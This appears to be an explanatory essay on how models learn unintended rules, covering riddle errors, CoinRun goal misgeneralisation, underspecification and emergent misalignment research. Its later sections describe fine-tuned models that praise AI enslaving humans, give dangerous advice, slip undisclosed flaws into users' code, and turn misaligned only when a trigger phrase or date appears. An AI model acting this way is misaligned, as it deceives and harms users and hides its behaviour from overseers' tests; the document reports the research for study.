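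The comparison fits errors in which one wrong word suits the theme of a question, such as giving the horse's name in answer to the altered cowboy riddle, or answering "France" when an antonym has made the question about Paris senseless. Answering the question that somebody probably meant may even be sensible, as long as the reply mentions the discrepancy. "Two, but it was Noah" would be better than either "two" or a refusal to answer.

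The riddle experiment is weak evidence that people are much less prone to this, because it compares models that knew the riddles with people who mostly didn't. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who were already familiar with a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorised answer to mislead them, which helps explain why they did badly on the originals and well on the altered versions. A fairer test would give the altered riddles to people who have memorised the originals.

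The reply is much weaker for pictures. Human accuracy on the altered pictures in *CounterCount* was 97.5%, although people saw each one for only a few seconds. That figure is based on the majority answer of 25 people, so individuals must have made more errors, but those errors are unlikely to explain the gap of 48 percentage points. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people with limited time scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of its pictures were hard for people too. Still, people can usually see a fifth leg on a dog even though they know that dogs have four.

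Adversarial changes can mislead people too. In a 2018 study by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, people saw altered images for less than a tenth of a second, and the changes made them choose the wrong category more often. With more time, people usually recognise such pictures easily. The similarity between people and models is therefore limited to first impressions, and it does not extend to the failures of a model that has the whole image available while it answers.

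### Whether step-by-step reasoning removes the errors

Another reply is that models make these errors in a quick first answer and can correct them by reasoning step by step. This works best for uncommon tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their earlier tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Earlier models had been much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9% on the second-letter version and 100% on the usual one.

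The effect returned on harder tasks. When asked to sort words that all began with the same letter, o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy also still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging on the cipher task from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to produce more reasoning before giving an improbable answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model also writes its reasoning by predicting text, so each step is biased towards what is likely.

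Reasoning has helped less with pictures. In *CounterCount*, it raised the accuracy of four open models on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The two closed models were not tested this way, so their results could be better with reasoning. Among the models of 2025, those that reasoned counted the pieces on altered chessboards far better than those that did not, but none of them exceeded 10% on animal legs. As the amount of reasoning increased, accuracy across a range of pictures rose to about 40% and then fell. A model that has already mistaken an altered dog for a normal one can carry that mistake through its reasoning.

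The riddle and template studies did not test reasoning, which may remove many of those errors. An altered riddle contains all the necessary information in a few words, and a model that counts the days from Friday to Monday will find the answer. The tests of reasoning described here did not include adversarial examples.

A model also has to detect when a question needs more reasoning. Vo and colleagues found that o3 used no reasoning in 36.1% of cases, and that o4-mini used its tools for cropping and enlarging images on only 29.66% of the questions. They attribute this to the models' overconfidence in what they already knew. When o4-mini did use the tools, its accuracy kept rising the longer it worked. For arithmetic and ciphers, McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run a program, which would calculate 7/5 × 328 + 31 as reliably as the conversion to Fahrenheit. The model would still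 have to write the program for the calculation it was given rather than the more familiar one.

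## When the training data leave open which rule to learn

Training data, like inputs, can be ambiguous: two or more rules may fit every example but lead to different behaviour on inputs the examples do not cover. A user who notices that a chatbot has misread a request can correct it in the next message, but developers usually cannot tell from the training examples which rule a model has learned, because each rule produces the right output on all of them.

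Even a small gap in the training data can leave many rules that fit. Suppose a classifier has to answer yes or no for ten kinds of input, and its training data cover seven of them. Each of the other three could have either answer, so 2³ = 8 rules fit the data. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, and even the simplest may not be the one the developers intended.

### The coin at the end of the level

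Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game called CoinRun to demonstrate the problem. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Training lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

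Both "get the coin" and "go right" earn the full reward on these levels, so more training on similar levels could not distinguish the two rules. When the researchers separated them by putting the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so its skills worked on the new levels even though it pursued the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a representation of a goal.

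Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with a control. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. A simple program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any tendency to seek the coin. In one level, the coin lay in view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

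"Go to the wall" would also have fitted the training levels. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent moved through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which suggests it had learned "go right" instead. However, the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. So the same data led two parts of one network to learn different wrong rules.

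A few informative examples can be enough to prevent this. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. A maze task required more variety, because an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

A network can also learn the wrong rule when the data do contain evidence against it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which agents gained a point for each apple, lost one when a monster caught them, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so missed apples, although shields had never earned them points. Agents trained on 100-step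 games did not make this mistake, because they had experienced periods without monsters.

Armstrong and colleagues work for a company that offers its own solution. Its algorithm used new levels, without any reward from them, to produce two candidate rules, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. After a person chose between them, the agent trained further on the chosen rule and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The company's interest is a reason for caution about the method's wider promise, but the design illustrates that when the data fit two rules equally well, the information needed to choose between them has to come from another source.

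### Linear and hierarchical rules in language

Language offers similar choices. In a row of balls coloured green, blue, green and blue, "the second blue ball" could in principle mean the ball in second place, which is blue. This is the linear reading. On the hierarchical reading, "second" applies to the phrase "blue ball", so the answer is the ball in fourth place. Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, showed such rows to 20 speakers of Dutch, which uses the same word order. Of the answers that fit one of the two readings, 99.8% fit the hierarchical one.

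If the row begins with two blue balls, both readings refer to the ball in second place. The researchers trained an LSTM on 100 of these ambiguous trials and then tested it on rows where the readings differ. When the row contained a target, the network gave the linear answer 76.2% of the time and never gave the hierarchical one. It could learn the hierarchical rule, since it reached 97–100% accuracy on such trials after about 700 examples that fitted only that rule. But the linear rule is easier to learn because "second" then always means position 2, whereas the hierarchical answer can be in any position from 3 to 8. Even when 90 of 100 training trials fitted only the hierarchical rule, a substantial share of its answers were still linear.

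The comparison with people is uneven because the participants had heard Dutch all their lives, while the network started with random weights and was trained only on the experiment's data. Coopmans and colleagues acknowledge that more natural training data might strengthen the hierarchical preference.

Other researchers have tested networks on how English forms questions. Turning "The dog has eaten" into "Has the dog eaten?" fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking has eaten", which the linear rule turns into "Is the dog that barking has eaten?" *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that networks choosing between a linear and a hierarchical option can score close to 0, although guessing would give about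 50%. A network that scores this low has learned the wrong rule rather than no rule.

In 2022 Aaron Mueller and colleagues found that pretraining changes this preference. Networks trained from scratch to transform sentences did not generalise hierarchically, but networks first pretrained on large amounts of text did. Both were given the same ambiguous examples, but the pretraining text also included many ordinary sentences that only the hierarchical rule explains.

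### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The CoinRun agents learned the same wrong rule in repeated training runs, but in other cases the rule a model learns depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images. The table shows each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

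| Test images | 50 standard networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best test score would not reliably get the most robust one. More pretraining data raised accuracy on every test but did not remove the differences between copies.

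D'Amour and colleagues call this situation underspecification, by which they mean that the training procedure does not determine which of several equally accurate models it returns. They illustrate it with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so early case numbers cannot distinguish between them. The predicted peaks are very different. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

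1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD,

which is about 30% for the slower disease (βD = 3) and under 5% for the faster one (βD = 1.4). A program that fits the early data perfectly may return either pair of values, depending on where its search began.

The same thing happens in systems meant for practical use. Ten copies of a program that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina performed similarly on images from the types of camera in their training data, but differed more on images from a new type. When 100 fine-tuned versions of BERT judged how similar two sentences were, their scores all had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The versions differed much more in how closely their associations between gender and profession matched the actual share of women in each profession, with correlations ranging from about 0.3 to 0.7.

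The sentence-template shortcut in the previous section arose because the training data made grammar the main clue. In this section, the training data fit more than one rule, and a model without a shortcut would have scored just as well. Developers therefore need not give up accuracy to avoid the shortcut, but they need to test for the specific behaviour they want, because more test data from the original source will not show which rule a model has learned.

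### Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, for instance, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

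The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the user asked for the code for a computer security class, so the flaws alone were not responsible. Code with hidden flaws fits both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "act against the user's interests". When the user requests flawed code for teaching, the broad rule explains the examples much less well. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code, so the effect was more than a loss of the tendency to refuse.

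In a further experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none without it. A developer who tested the model without the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

Later work by Betley and colleagues, published in December 2025, showed that the training examples need not be harmful. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then often answered unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. A control model trained on modern bird names did not do this. The outdated names fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the nineteenth century would", and the model learned the broader rule.

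Another set of training data contained 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the fine-tuned model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers also trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The fine-tuning data contained no such goals, so the model must have relied on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

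### Replications and doubts about the measurements

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment, but at very different rates. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. On a separate test, the model's honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

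*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. But Llama-3.3-70B is much smaller than those two models, so size can't be a strict requirement. The difference may come from the training data or from how consistent an effect had to be to count. The study also found that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

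The effect may also depend on superficial properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, mostly because of a difference in response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar without changing the content, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. This is a reason to distrust claims about how permanent the change is, but the researchers did reproduce the misalignment.

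The measurements are uncertain too. A language model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the misalignment rate measured for the same answers. A model may also give bad answers because training has made it less capable, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and measures capability and coherence alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. A single rate such as 20% or 40.7% is best read as evidence that the effect exists, since rates from different studies are not comparable.

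### Why the broad rule wins

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as an open question and lists the main explanations. One is that the model already represents a misaligned persona, a kind of character learned from human text, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. Another is based on the intention or context that the examples imply, and a third on properties of the training process.

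*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the outcome depends on what the model has learned beforehand. The researchers could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning from its representations of the test questions before the fine-tuning. This fits the persona explanation, but also any other account in which pretraining determines which questions the fine-tuning affects.

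The security-class control is the best evidence for implied intention, because it changed the apparent reason for the code but not the code itself. Inoculation prompting uses the same idea. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the examples show a model following instructions rather than doing harm without being asked. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. This reduces the unwanted behaviour but does not remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that suitable prompts can still bring it out, and that after three methods of prevention, certain triggers still produced it, including entirely harmless prompts.

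Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad rule is easier to learn. They trained a model to give bad advice in only one area by penalising changes to its behaviour elsewhere, but the broad solution fitted the data better and was less affected by small changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, but no strong run fitted the narrow data as well while leaving the model better aligned in general.

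These explanations are compatible. Pretraining may already have given the model a representation of a harmful character, the training examples may fit that character, and training may then strengthen it because this takes less change than learning a new exception for code. If so, emergent misalignment has the same structure as the CoinRun failure, with the model learning "act against the user" as the CoinRun agent learned "go right".

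### Whether broad human data favour the intended rule

A CoinRun agent learns only from its training levels, whereas a language model has already learned concepts from a vast amount of human writing before fine-tuning begins. One could therefore argue that language models are much less likely to learn an unintended rule. People who give examples usually mean the rule that other people would infer from them, and a model that has learned human concepts should also learn that rule easily.

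The evidence supports part of this argument. Varied data break up accidental correlations, as happened when the coin was moved in 2% of levels, and human text is far more varied than any set of game levels. Mueller and colleagues' result also shows that pretraining can make models favour the right rule instead of the wrong one. Even the fine-tuned models that went wrong mostly learned rules that people can recognise, such as speaking like someone from the nineteenth century.

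But varied data help only with the correlations they break, and the narrower data that developers use after pretraining can introduce new ones. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, with ten examples of evaluating an expression such as "j + o − 6". Each example contained exactly two unknown values, and the computer asked for both before it answered. Given "6 + 2", Gopher often asked "What's 6?" It followed the pattern of always asking something first, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. Current models would probably not make this particular mistake, but Gopher followed the wrong rule despite having learned from broad human data.

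The weakest premise is that a rule that comes naturally to a model trained on human text will be the intended one. Human text describes con artists and tyrants as well as helpful assistants. A person who discovered that a programmer had secretly put flaws in a client's code might also suspect the programmer of wider dishonesty. The model's broad generalisation from such code resembles that inference, so one could blame the data rather than the model. This defence works less well for the bird names, because a person asked to copy those examples would use old names for birds without starting to treat the telegraph as a recent invention.

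Changing the pretraining data helps only partly. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues compared models whose pretraining data portrayed AI systems differently. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that models trained on all four versions of the pretraining data showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, including those with the lowest rate beforehand.
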